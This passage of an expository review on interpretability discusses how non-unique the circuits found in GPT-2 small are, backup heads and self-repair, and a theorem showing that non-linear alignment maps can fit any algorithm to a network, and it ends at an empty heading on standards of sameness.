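They also trained a larger network to distinguish MNIST images of handwritten zeros and ones. Its final layers, with 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons, were small enough to search exhaustively, and 3,209 circuits reproduced their output. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits. All of them passed only the circuit test, so a larger network and real images do not make that test more discriminating.

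### Ties in a language model

Researchers often test circuit methods on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The usual task is *indirect object identification*. Given a text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

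Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that could do this task on their own, and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the distinct connections in the two. Across twenty such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

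These circuits tie on the test used for the 85 XOR circuits, which deletes everything outside the circuit. Each is enough in isolation, but neither takes over in the model when the other is deleted. When the researchers deleted the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though more than 90 percent of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the second circuit.

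Chen and colleagues also show that the result depends on the outcome recorded. They repeated the search with another method, Edge Pruning, from different random starts. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6 percent of their connections when a circuit only had to pick the right name, and 34 percent when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Recording a more detailed outcome narrowed the choice of circuits, as it did the choice between the rotated maps of the AND network.

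### Circuits that vary with the analyst's choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would report the same circuit. The study varied seven choices on GPT-2 small and the same naming task:

- the method for finding the circuit;
- the way of removing components;
- the altered prompts that supply replacement activations;
- the measure of success;
- the threshold for the circuit's size;
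- the wording of the prompts;
- the random sample of prompts.

Every option came from published software. After excluding one method that crashed, Mahale ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement described which part of the model was responsible and how widely the computation was spread.

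Two randomly chosen combinations of choices gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement credited the early layers, and the next most common the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections. Holding the measure of success constant lowered the disagreement to 59.4 percent, more than fixing any other single choice. Fixing the method of removing components lowered it only to 70.1 percent, but that method and the source of replacement activations together accounted for 78.8 percent of the variation in circuit size.

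Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, 27.5 percent of pairs led to different statements, compared with 42.3 percent for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry some information about the model.

Differently built circuits might still do the same thing. Mahale cites a study by Bayat Makou and colleagues that found this when they varied the input text and kept the task fixed. Mahale therefore checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 percent of prompts, but nearly all of this agreement would be expected by chance, given how often each circuit was right. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

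These circuits give different answers on the ordinary prompts with no further intervention, so they are not equivalent relative to any set that includes those prompts. Many are also poor explanations. About a third have only ten connections, and circuits of the least accurate size averaged 51 percent accuracy. The study shows that the standard methods are unreliable on one model and one task, but it does not show that GPT-2 small has thousands of equally good explanations.

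### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers sometimes report that changing a group of neurons changes a model's answer. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B, and its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. For each question put to smaller models, Yavuz selected twelve neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them.

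One experiment tested Qwen3-0.6B on questions about capital cities. Setting the twelve selected neurons to zero reduced the model's margin, the gap between its scores for the right and wrong answers, by 27 percent, while setting twelve random neurons to zero barely changed it. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because these activations hardly vary from question to question. This replacement test gives no evidence that the neurons hold anything specific to the question, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but a researcher who permitted only setting neurons to zero could conclude that they do. The model may instead rely on a nearly constant signal from these neurons.

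A second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. Yavuz ran the first-step question alone, copied the activations of twelve neurons into the full question, and checked whether the model then scored the first-step answer higher. This happened for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

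Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Among the questions whose answer the full group changed, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

The rest of the data suggests that such separate subsets are not rival explanations. Few pairs of neurons had a joint effect much different from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and each of four neurons can reduce the lead by 2. Any two of them will then change the answer, so two pairs with no neuron in common can each change it. But a single account, in which each neuron contributes 2 points, covers every subset. The subsets look like rivals because we recorded only whether the answer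 changed.

This reading fits another of Yavuz's results. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the original margin was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data. The two-step experiment covers at most eleven questions per model, and the study examines only neurons selected in advance at the last position in the text.

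### Backup heads and self-repair

So far, additional interventions have mostly counted against explanations, but they can also reveal components that an explanation left out. *Ablation* means removing a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average. If the network has a backup for a component, ablating only that component may change very little, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the component does not matter.

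The best-known case is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In this account, some heads detect which name appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and *name mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output. The paper also identifies *backup name mover heads*, which normally do not copy the name but begin to do so when the regular name movers are removed.

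Later work found similar compensation elsewhere and called it *self-repair*. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described it between whole layers of the model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to LayerNorm, which rescales activations, and part to neurons that normally work against the ablated head. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

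*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared single and joint removal in the name-copying circuit. Removing all three name movers reduces the model's margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

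To check that the backups cause the recovery, the researchers removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, so they could not respond. The model lost a further 0.57 of the margin.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups cannot be found by examining components one at a time. They construct a model with a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component. The two have the same activations and the same local influence on the output, and ablating either one alone has no effect. They differ only after the main component is ablated, because ablating the backup as well then changes the output, while ablating the irrelevant component still does not.

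Their method therefore measures each head's ablation effect before and after removing the main heads, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model and 50 percent for chance. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40 percent, so the result depends on removing the main heads and not just on disturbing the model.

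A joint effect shows that connections interact, but it does not by itself establish that they are redundant. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 small such that removing any one leaves accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, but removing any two reduces it to about 31 percent. The three form a single chain, from the input through an early layer to one attention head and then to the output. If this chain were one of two independent routes, cutting it twice should do no more harm than cutting it once. Accuracy after the joint removal is also below the 50 percent that guessing would give, so the model usually favours the wrong name.

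### Dormant spares or standing counterweights

Ablating a single component and measuring how others respond cannot distinguish between two explanations of self-repair. The other components may be inactive until something fails, or they may always counteract the main component in proportion to its output, so that ablating it only changes how strongly they do so.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, break this tie with graded interventions. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these core neurons in steps from their normal value (a dose of +1) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (−1). At each dose λ, they measured how much another unit contributed to the right answer. The contribution followed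 a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons. If γ is negative, the unit is a *counterweight*, which supports the right answer more as the core neurons support it less. A dormant spare would instead stay flat until some dose and rise after it. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two doses in between, with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range.

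Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units downstream of the core neurons. Of these, 52 were counterweights, 16 moved with the core neurons, and 13 had no reliable slope. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the ordinary operation of connections that exist before any ablation.

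Gong and colleagues' measurements partly support this view. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers, so as a group they were not fully dormant. A head that adds to the right answer can still be a counterweight, because a counterweight is defined by how its contribution changes. But Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and three of the ten heads did not fit the law.

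*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that more than one mechanism explains how other heads respond when retrieval heads are removed. In one experiment, ten heads that retrieve information were removed from Pythia-410M one after another. With each removal, backup heads responded more strongly, and heads that normally suppress copying did so less. By the tenth removal, the suppression had almost disappeared. A second experiment left the retrieval heads running and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads again suppressed copying less, but the backup heads' contributions barely changed or fell slightly. The backup response therefore depends on more than the loss of that direct input.

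On either account, a list of name movers is an incomplete explanation of how GPT-2 small copies names, because it leads to the wrong prediction about what happens when they are removed.

### Fewer explanations with more parts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler version of the network with two copies of the AND circuit. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass the circuit test.

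Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. This preference also discards the circuit that contains both, the only one that still predicts correctly when we set A and B to 1 in turn.

Adding these interventions reduces the number of explanations from three to one, and the remaining explanation implies that either component can do the job without the other. A larger set of permitted interventions can therefore break a tie between explanations and reveal redundancy in the same experiment. An adequate explanation must then mention more parts, but the number of explanations can only fall, by the definition of equivalence.

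In this example, it is obvious which interventions to add, but in general there are many combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and a backup may itself have a backup. Gong and colleagues' method avoids testing every combination by starting from a known set of main heads, so it can only find backups for components that someone has already identified.

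## What happens when richer alignment maps are allowed

Allowing more alignment maps can add candidates but never remove them. For example, allowing rotations admitted the AND algorithm on the AND network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues show the extent of this effect when any invertible function may serve as a map.

### Three classes of map

To build a map, Sutter and colleagues first apply an invertible function φ that turns a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. They then assign each high-level variable a separate subset of these coordinates, with a rule for reading its value from them. They compare three classes of φ, each containing the one before it.

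| Class | What φ may do | What it assumes about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing, so the coordinates are the neurons | Each variable has its own neurons (the *privileged bases hypothesis*) |
| Orthogonal linear | Rotate or reflect the axes | Each variable has its own directions in the space of activations (the *linear representation hypothesis*) |
| Non-linear | Bend or stretch the space in any way that can be undone | A variable may follow curves or more complicated shapes (the *non-linear representation hypothesis*) |

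A class of alignment maps that is too narrow will miss variables that the network uses, and even rotations may be too narrow. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences, and found that the networks used a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its magnitude to store the symbol's position in the sequence. But as of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

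### How distributed alignment search learns a map

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) is the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced for finding rotations by gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and apply the current rotation to both hidden states.
3. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base state with those from the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
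4. Make the matching swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers.
5. Adjust the rotation so that the answers agree more often, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to use. The same steps work for any invertible, differentiable φ, so a researcher can replace the rotation with a more flexible map.

Training scores a map only on whether the final answers are right. Finding where the network itself stores a variable improves that score only insofar as it makes more of the answers right.

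Even a rotation with a perfect score can therefore mislead. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found coordinates that matched a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 100 percent. But a second rotation split these coordinates almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words. The network was storing the two words, and the researchers were describing a relation between them. In the network that compares two pairs of objects, trying to split an "equal" variable in the same way scored about 51 percent, no better than chance, so that network does seem to store the relation.

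### A map that makes the wrong algorithm fit

The AND network is small enough to show what a non-linear map can do. One algorithm for AND has a single intermediate variable, E, which is true when the two inputs are equal. It outputs true if E is true and x1 is 1, which is correct on all four inputs. But the network only adds weighted inputs, and no neuron computes whether they are equal.

No linear map can make this algorithm pass. On the base input [1, 0], O is −0.52. If we swap in E from [0, 0] or [1, 1], the algorithm's answer becomes true, so each swap must raise O by more than 0.52. If we swap in E from [0, 1], the answer must stay false. But in this network, the effect of a linear swap is proportional to the difference between source and base, and the difference between [0, 1] and [1, 0] is the sum of the other two differences. The swap from [0, 1] therefore raises O by more than 1.04,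 and the network's answer wrongly becomes true.

With non-linear maps, we can instead number the inputs [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1] from 1 to 4 and choose a φ that sends the hidden state for input *k* to the point (*k*, *k*). Each coordinate then identifies the input by itself. We assign the first coordinate to E, reading 1 and 4 as true and 2 and 3 as false.

Swapping E with base [1, 0] and source [0, 0] produces the point (1, 3). No input leads to this point, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for, and we choose one from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The table does this for every source with base [1, 0].

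| Source | Point after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Hidden state we assign | O | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | (1, 3) | T | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.20 | T |
| [0, 1] | (2, 3) | F | (0.1, 0.1) | −1.60 | F |
| [1, 0] | (3, 3) | F | (0.94, 0.34), as in the normal run | −0.52 | F |
| [1, 1] | (4, 3) | T | (1.1, 1.0) | 0.30 | T |

The other bases work the same way. Of the twelve swaps between different inputs, three need a hidden state with O above zero and nine need one with O below zero. There are infinitely many of each, so we can keep φ invertible by giving each swap a different one. All sixteen swaps then match, and the IIA is 100 percent. But we checked for equality when we filled in the table, and the network only turned the hidden states we chose into answers.

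### The theorem and its five assumptions

Theorem 1 of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* extends this construction to networks with many layers and algorithms with many variables. It makes five assumptions:

- *Countable inputs.* One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and for digital images of a fixed size.
- *Input-injectivity.* Different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, so each hidden state still determines the input.
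- *Output-surjectivity.* In every layer, for each possible answer, some hidden state leads the rest of the network to give that answer.
- *Matching order.* The network is deep and wide enough to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- *Task success.* The network gives the correct answer on every input.

Given these, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network over *input-restricted interventions*. These interventions set each variable to a value it takes on some input, possibly while other input-restricted interventions are applied.

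The proof works through the network one layer at a time. Only countably many hidden states can arise, while the real numbers are uncountable, so φ can give every state a different number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then determines the whole state, and therefore the value of any variable we assign to that coordinate. The spare coordinate carries the values of earlier variables forward, including any that an intervention has changed.

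A swap mixes coordinates from different states and usually produces a point that matches no unmodified state. The mixture contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer. By output-surjectivity, some hidden state leads to this answer. Small changes to that state don't alter the answer, because the network is continuous, so there are uncountably many suitable states. There are only countably many mixtures, so an unused state is available for each one.

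The theorem covers swaps of several variables at once. These joint swaps refuted explanations of the XOR network that had passed every swap of one variable, but they can't refute an algorithm whose map follows this construction.

Some of the assumptions can fail. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy input-injectivity when their weights are random and rounding is ignored. But other networks may merge different inputs into one hidden state. If a layer no longer distinguishes two inputs on which a variable differs, even an unrestricted map can't place the variable there. Output-surjectivity can also fail, because some language models have words in their vocabulary that they can never rank first.

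### What trained maps match in practice

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. To see whether gradient descent can find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a RevNet, a neural network whose computation can be run backwards. They tested the resulting maps on interventions they had not used in training.

The first experiments used the pair-comparison task. When the alignment maps are rotations, the algorithm that computes both equalities fits the first layer of a trained network well and the third layer badly, as in the original DAS experiments. A researcher might conclude that the network computes the equalities early and then stops representing them in a usable form. When the alignment map is a ten-layer RevNet, the algorithm fits all three layers almost perfectly, so differences in fit no longer help locate where the network represents the equalities.

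They then applied the method to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The most complex maps reached an IIA above 80 percent. This is possible because every test case includes at least one swap, and the score only measures whether the answer after the swap is right. The map can therefore supply a solution that the network lacks.

The results on language models were more extreme. The task was again indirect object identification. The algorithm's one variable records whether the names, including the one to be predicted, come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest of the Pythia models tested, which ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters, learned the task, but non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 percent on untrained models of every size. The fit was somewhat worse for the two smallest models after training, possibly because their hidden states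 had become harder for the map to tell apart.

Nobody knows which algorithm the trained networks in these experiments use, so Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to use a known one. Let A, B and C each be true when a particular pair of vectors is equal. The task is to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", which always has the same value as "B and (A or C)". The two formulas suggest two algorithms with different intermediate variables. For each algorithm, they trained a network to carry that algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer, then tested both algorithms there.

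| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA with neurons or rotations | IIA with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | the same one | about 100% | about 100% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | about 75% | almost 100% |
| B and (A or C) | the same one | about 100% | about 100% |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | about 65% | about 100% |

Simple maps identify the right algorithm in both networks, while non-linear maps fit the competing algorithms equally well. This is the clearest evidence that a richer class of maps can hide a real difference. It is weaker evidence that simple maps are the right choice for other networks, because training had placed the variables in separate neurons, where a simple map was bound to find them.

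### The algorithm that stayed near 50 percent

One algorithm for the pair-comparison task copies the first object into its only intermediate variable and makes all the comparisons in the final step. Its IIA stayed around 50 percent, or chance level, with every map, whether neurons, rotations or RevNets.

This appears to contradict the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether one of its assumptions, that different inputs produce different hidden states, had failed. They ran 1.28 million random inputs through the network and found no two with the same hidden state. Nine repetitions gave the same result.

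The RevNet was the more likely cause. It exceeded 99 percent on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but never exceeded 55 percent when there were 1.28 million. It could therefore learn a suitable map for a small set of swaps, but a map for the full set seems to have been too complicated for a RevNet of that size.

Measurements of the hidden states suggest that this happens because the trained network pushes together the hidden states of inputs that differ only in which objects they contain. A map that has to recover the first object must separate them again. In the third layer, the closest hidden states were about 0.0003 apart for inputs that agreed on both equalities and about 0.015 apart for inputs that disagreed.

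The theorem puts no limit on how complicated φ may be, so this failure is not a counterexample. The failure also doesn't show that the hidden layer has lost the identity of the first object. But a non-linear map of limited size can distinguish between algorithms, since the RevNet that failed here fitted the equality algorithms almost perfectly. Which algorithms it distinguishes depends partly on what information the network makes easy to extract and partly on the size of map the researcher chose.

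### An older argument about rocks and automata

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose one goes through the states A, B, A. A rock is always changing slightly, so at three successive moments it is in different physical states, *p*, *q* and *r*. If we define A as "*p* or *r*" and B as "*q*", the rock has gone through A, B, A. Searle made a related argument in 1992.

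Chalmers replied that the correspondence must hold beyond a single run. It must also cover what the system would have done in other states or with other inputs, which we have no reason to expect of the rock. He also required the automaton's state to have several components, each matched to a separate part of the system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises this exchange and notes the rejoinder that if we may define states however we like, including as long lists of alternatives, we can match even the full set of what-if conditions.

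Causal abstraction was meant to satisfy demands like those of Chalmers by using interventions to test what would happen under other conditions and by giving each variable its own coordinates. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument. The theorem claims less in one respect, since it applies only to networks that already solve the task and so excludes objects such as rocks.

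Chalmers's reply relies on the term *part*, but after an arbitrary φ, a coordinate need not correspond to anything we would ordinarily call a part of the network. Requiring parts to be groups of neurons would also rule out the 20-degree rotation on the AND network, which is about as good an explanation as we could want.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) offers another reply to Putnam, arguing that relabelling states after the fact creates no independent outputs. A wall does not give different outputs for different inputs, whatever we call its states. This reply works against Putnam's argument but not against the theorem, because a neural network does respond to its inputs, and each swap physically changes its hidden state and often its answer.

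### Whether generalisation sets a limit

Geiger and colleagues accept much of the theorem's conclusion. They define implementation relative to a class of maps and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any class. Even a contrived map lets us control the network perfectly in the algorithm's terms, and on a purely interventionist view it is hard to see what more implementation would require. Their only objection is that some of these claims, though true, don't explain much.

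If we only wanted to explain a single network's answers on a fixed list of inputs, Geiger and colleagues doubt we could ask for more. But researchers usually want to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training, and the task itself often has vague boundaries. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child judges whether the two items in each pair are the same and then compares the two judgements, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided they can tell up from down. This prediction depends on the new inputs reaching the variable for "same" in the right way. Geiger and colleagues think this is likely when the variable is "native" to how the system works, and unlikely when a contrived map defines it. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour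 on altered versions of a task.

Sutter and colleagues similarly note that their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

One of their experiments supports this. In the main tests on Pythia, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored 100 percent on the trained one. Rotations also did fairly well on the trained model. Unlike the original test, this one distinguishes a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't.

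However, requiring maps to generalise does not reduce the set of algorithms that some map can fit. The theorem's assumptions cover the new names as well as the old ones, so if a network meets them, every algorithm has a map that fits perfectly on all the names. The experiment with new names shows what gradient descent finds with one kind of RevNet and one set of training data. A larger RevNet or more varied names might give a different result, so a researcher who requires maps to generalise is in effect choosing a training procedure.

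The verdict also depends on which inputs count as new. The untrained Pythia models passed on new sentences and failed on new names. On the pair-comparison task, the maps for the untrained network scored above 80 percent even though the test inputs were freshly drawn random vectors. If we require a map to generalise, we have to specify which inputs it must generalise to, and this is another decision about the permitted interventions.

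Testing alignment maps on inputs outside their training data doesn't always distinguish the right algorithm from a wrong one. On the two networks trained to use a known algorithm, the non-linear maps for the wrong algorithm also succeeded on such inputs. They might fail on new inputs of a different kind, like the new names.

A failure to generalise is also difficult to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in column addition. The maps were trained on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems for each of two versions of a model. On 64 new pairs, swapping the supposed carry produced the algorithm's exact predicted answer for one pair in one version and eight pairs in the other. Perhaps neither version represents the carry in the place examined. But the maps did almost as badly on the separate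 set of pairs used to choose between them, so the search may have had too little data.

Generalisation is a good reason to prefer some maps to others, but it doesn't determine which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues concede that the right restrictions may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. On the AND network, we can't test generalisation unless we permit inputs other than 0 and 1. Over the four ordinary inputs, the algorithm that checks for equality is still as well supported as the obvious one.

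### Limiting or scoring the complexity of a map

One could instead penalise complicated maps directly. Researchers faced this choice earlier with *probes*, small models trained to predict some property of an input from a network's hidden states. A powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself instead of finding it in the network. To address this, they proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and scoring the length of the description needed to encode the labels with the probe. Sutter and colleagues say probing researchers never settled the question.

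Their own results on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model show what such a plot would look like for maps. The model starts to learn the naming task at about training step 3,000. Eight-layer RevNets score almost 100 percent at every step, including before training. As the model learns, a high score no longer requires such a complex map. RevNets with one or two layers reach almost 100 percent only later in training, and the score for rotations rises roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

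Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the model represents the order of the names linearly, but they say they cannot justify it formally. They also point out that rotations sometimes score higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task. Similarly, in the original DAS experiments, rotations did no better than chance on small random networks, but their IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A map's power therefore depends on the network's size as well as the map's class.

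Recent work takes different positions on how much freedom to allow:

- *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map in advance. It builds a smaller version of a network by keeping some activations, and each of these corresponds only to itself. No search over maps takes place, so none can overfit, but the method can't describe a variable that is spread across neurons.
- Sun and Toneva use linear maps in their definition of a representation and limit how much these may magnify any difference between activations. A map can then not rely on differences too small to matter to the network.
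- *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) goes the other way and replaces the linear map with a learned invertible function, on the grounds that some interpretable features do not lie along straight lines.

Researchers have a strong incentive to use powerful maps when they compare methods by their scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition to locate causal variables in language models, in which a non-linear extension of DAS achieved the highest IIA. The organisers cautioned that further validation was needed to confirm that the model uses the variables this method found.

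*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its score does not prevent contrived maps. It lists three partial safeguards: assigning separate groups of low-level variables to each high-level variable, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. The theorem shows that intervening on several variables at once is not enough by itself, since the theorem's maps pass every joint swap. Assigning separate groups helps only if the groups consist of the network's original neurons, because the theorem's maps also give each variable its own coordinates. The paper leaves the question of simplicity to future work.

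A less ambitious safeguard is to compare each result with a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes applying the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and checking whether the trained network scores higher. The eight-layer maps on Pythia would fail this test, since they fit untrained models just as well. This approach needs no general rule for which maps are too complex, because the control adjusts for the power of the map used.

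But the paper calls beating the random-network control a low bar, and rival algorithms can both meet it. On the task with A, B and C, non-linear maps often scored above 80 percent on random networks and close to 100 percent for both algorithms on networks trained to use one of them. Both algorithms beat the control, so the comparison gives no reason to choose the one the network was trained to use.

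## When two explanations are one explanation in different variables

The AND algorithm and its relabelled copy in W1 and W2 are an easy case of one explanation written in different variables. Harder cases mix variables. For example, we can record two numbers directly or as their sum and difference, and compute either pair from the other. If we allow explanations to be rewritten this freely, many ties between explanations are not real disagreements, but some rewritings also change which variables count as causes.

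### How a translation works

*Causal Abstraction* defines a *bijective translation* as an invertible function τ from the complete states of one causal model to those of another. Each state has exactly one counterpart, so the translation loses no information, whereas an alignment map usually discards detail.

The function τ also fixes the mechanisms of the new model. To compute a new variable, we take a state in the new variables, translate it back, apply the old mechanisms, translate the result forward and read off the variable:

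new mechanisms(v) = τ(old mechanisms(τ⁻¹(v))).

Interventions on the new variables also have counterparts in the old ones. To set a new variable to a constant, we apply the old mechanisms, translate the result into the new variables, overwrite the chosen variable and translate back. *Causal Abstraction* proves that the commuting condition then always holds between the two models.

The 20-degree rotation of the AND network is a translation of this kind. It turns H1 and H2 into Y1 and Y2. Setting Y1 to 1 and leaving Y2 alone replaces the mechanisms of both neurons:

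H1 = 0.94 − 0.34·x2

H2 = 0.34 + 0.94·x2

Setting one of the new variables therefore changes both neurons at once. They still depend on x2, so the intervention does not hold either of them constant.

Compound changes can follow the same rules as hard interventions. Hard interventions on different variables can be applied in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable overrides an earlier one. Fixing the tens digit of a number and leaving its other digits as computed has both properties, although the number itself can still vary. Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 lacks the second property, because flipping it twice restores the original value. Under any translation between explanations, the counterparts of hard interventions keep both properties.

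### A circuit and its rival

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which translating between explanations has a less welcome result. It uses the XNOR function, which returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Two circuits each have four binary inputs, A1 to A4, two middle variables, and an output, C.

| | M | M* |
|---|---|---|
| First middle variable | B1 = XNOR(A1, A2) | D1 = XNOR(A1, A2) |
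| Second middle variable | B2 = XNOR(A3, A4) | D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4)) |
| Output | C = XNOR(B1, B2) | C = D2 |

M is the familiar algorithm for comparing two pairs of objects. M* computes D2 directly from the four inputs, and nothing in it depends on D1. Both circuits give the same output on all sixteen input combinations.

The translation from M* to M sets B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2). It is invertible, because D2 = XNOR(B1, B2). The table shows what several changes do on the input (0, 0, 0, 1).

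| Circuit | Change | Middle variables | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | none | B1 = 1, B2 = 0 | 0 |
| M | set B1 to 0 | B1 = 0, B2 = 0 | **1** |
| M* | none | D1 = 1, D2 = 0 | 0 |
| M* | set D1 to 0 | D1 = 0, D2 = 0 | **0** |
| M* | set D1 to 0 and make D2 = XOR(A3, A4) | D1 = 0, D2 = 1 | **1** |

Setting B1 to 0 changes the output, but setting D1 to 0 does not. If we set B1 and D1 to the same value on the same input, the two circuits disagree whenever that value differs from the normal one, which happens in 16 of the 32 possible cases.

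The last row of the table gives the true counterpart of setting B1 to 0. That intervention leaves B2 at XNOR(A3, A4), and D2 must equal XNOR(B1, B2). The mechanism for D2 therefore becomes XNOR(0, XNOR(A3, A4)), which is the same as XOR(A3, A4). (Geiger and colleagues describe this intervention as setting D1 to 1 and D2 to XNOR(A3, A4), but that is the counterpart of setting B1 to 1.)

The right replacement for D2 also depends on any earlier interventions. If someone has already fixed B2 at 1, then setting B1 to 0 must make D2 a constant 0. Using XOR(A3, A4) would undo the earlier intervention.

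Whether a change is simple or compound depends on the variables we start from, so M* is not inherently the more awkward description. Setting D1 to 0 is simple in M*, but in M it requires setting B1 to 0 and changing B2 to compensate, so that B2 is 1 exactly when an odd number of inputs are 1.

Whether the circuits are equivalent therefore depends on the permitted interventions. They are not equivalent if we may set only B1 in one circuit and only D1 in the other, but they are if we always set both middle variables. For example, setting B1 and B2 to 0 corresponds to setting D1 to 0 and D2 to 1, which requires no new mechanisms. If compound changes are also permitted, the circuits are equivalent under every intervention.

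### Proposed standards of sameness

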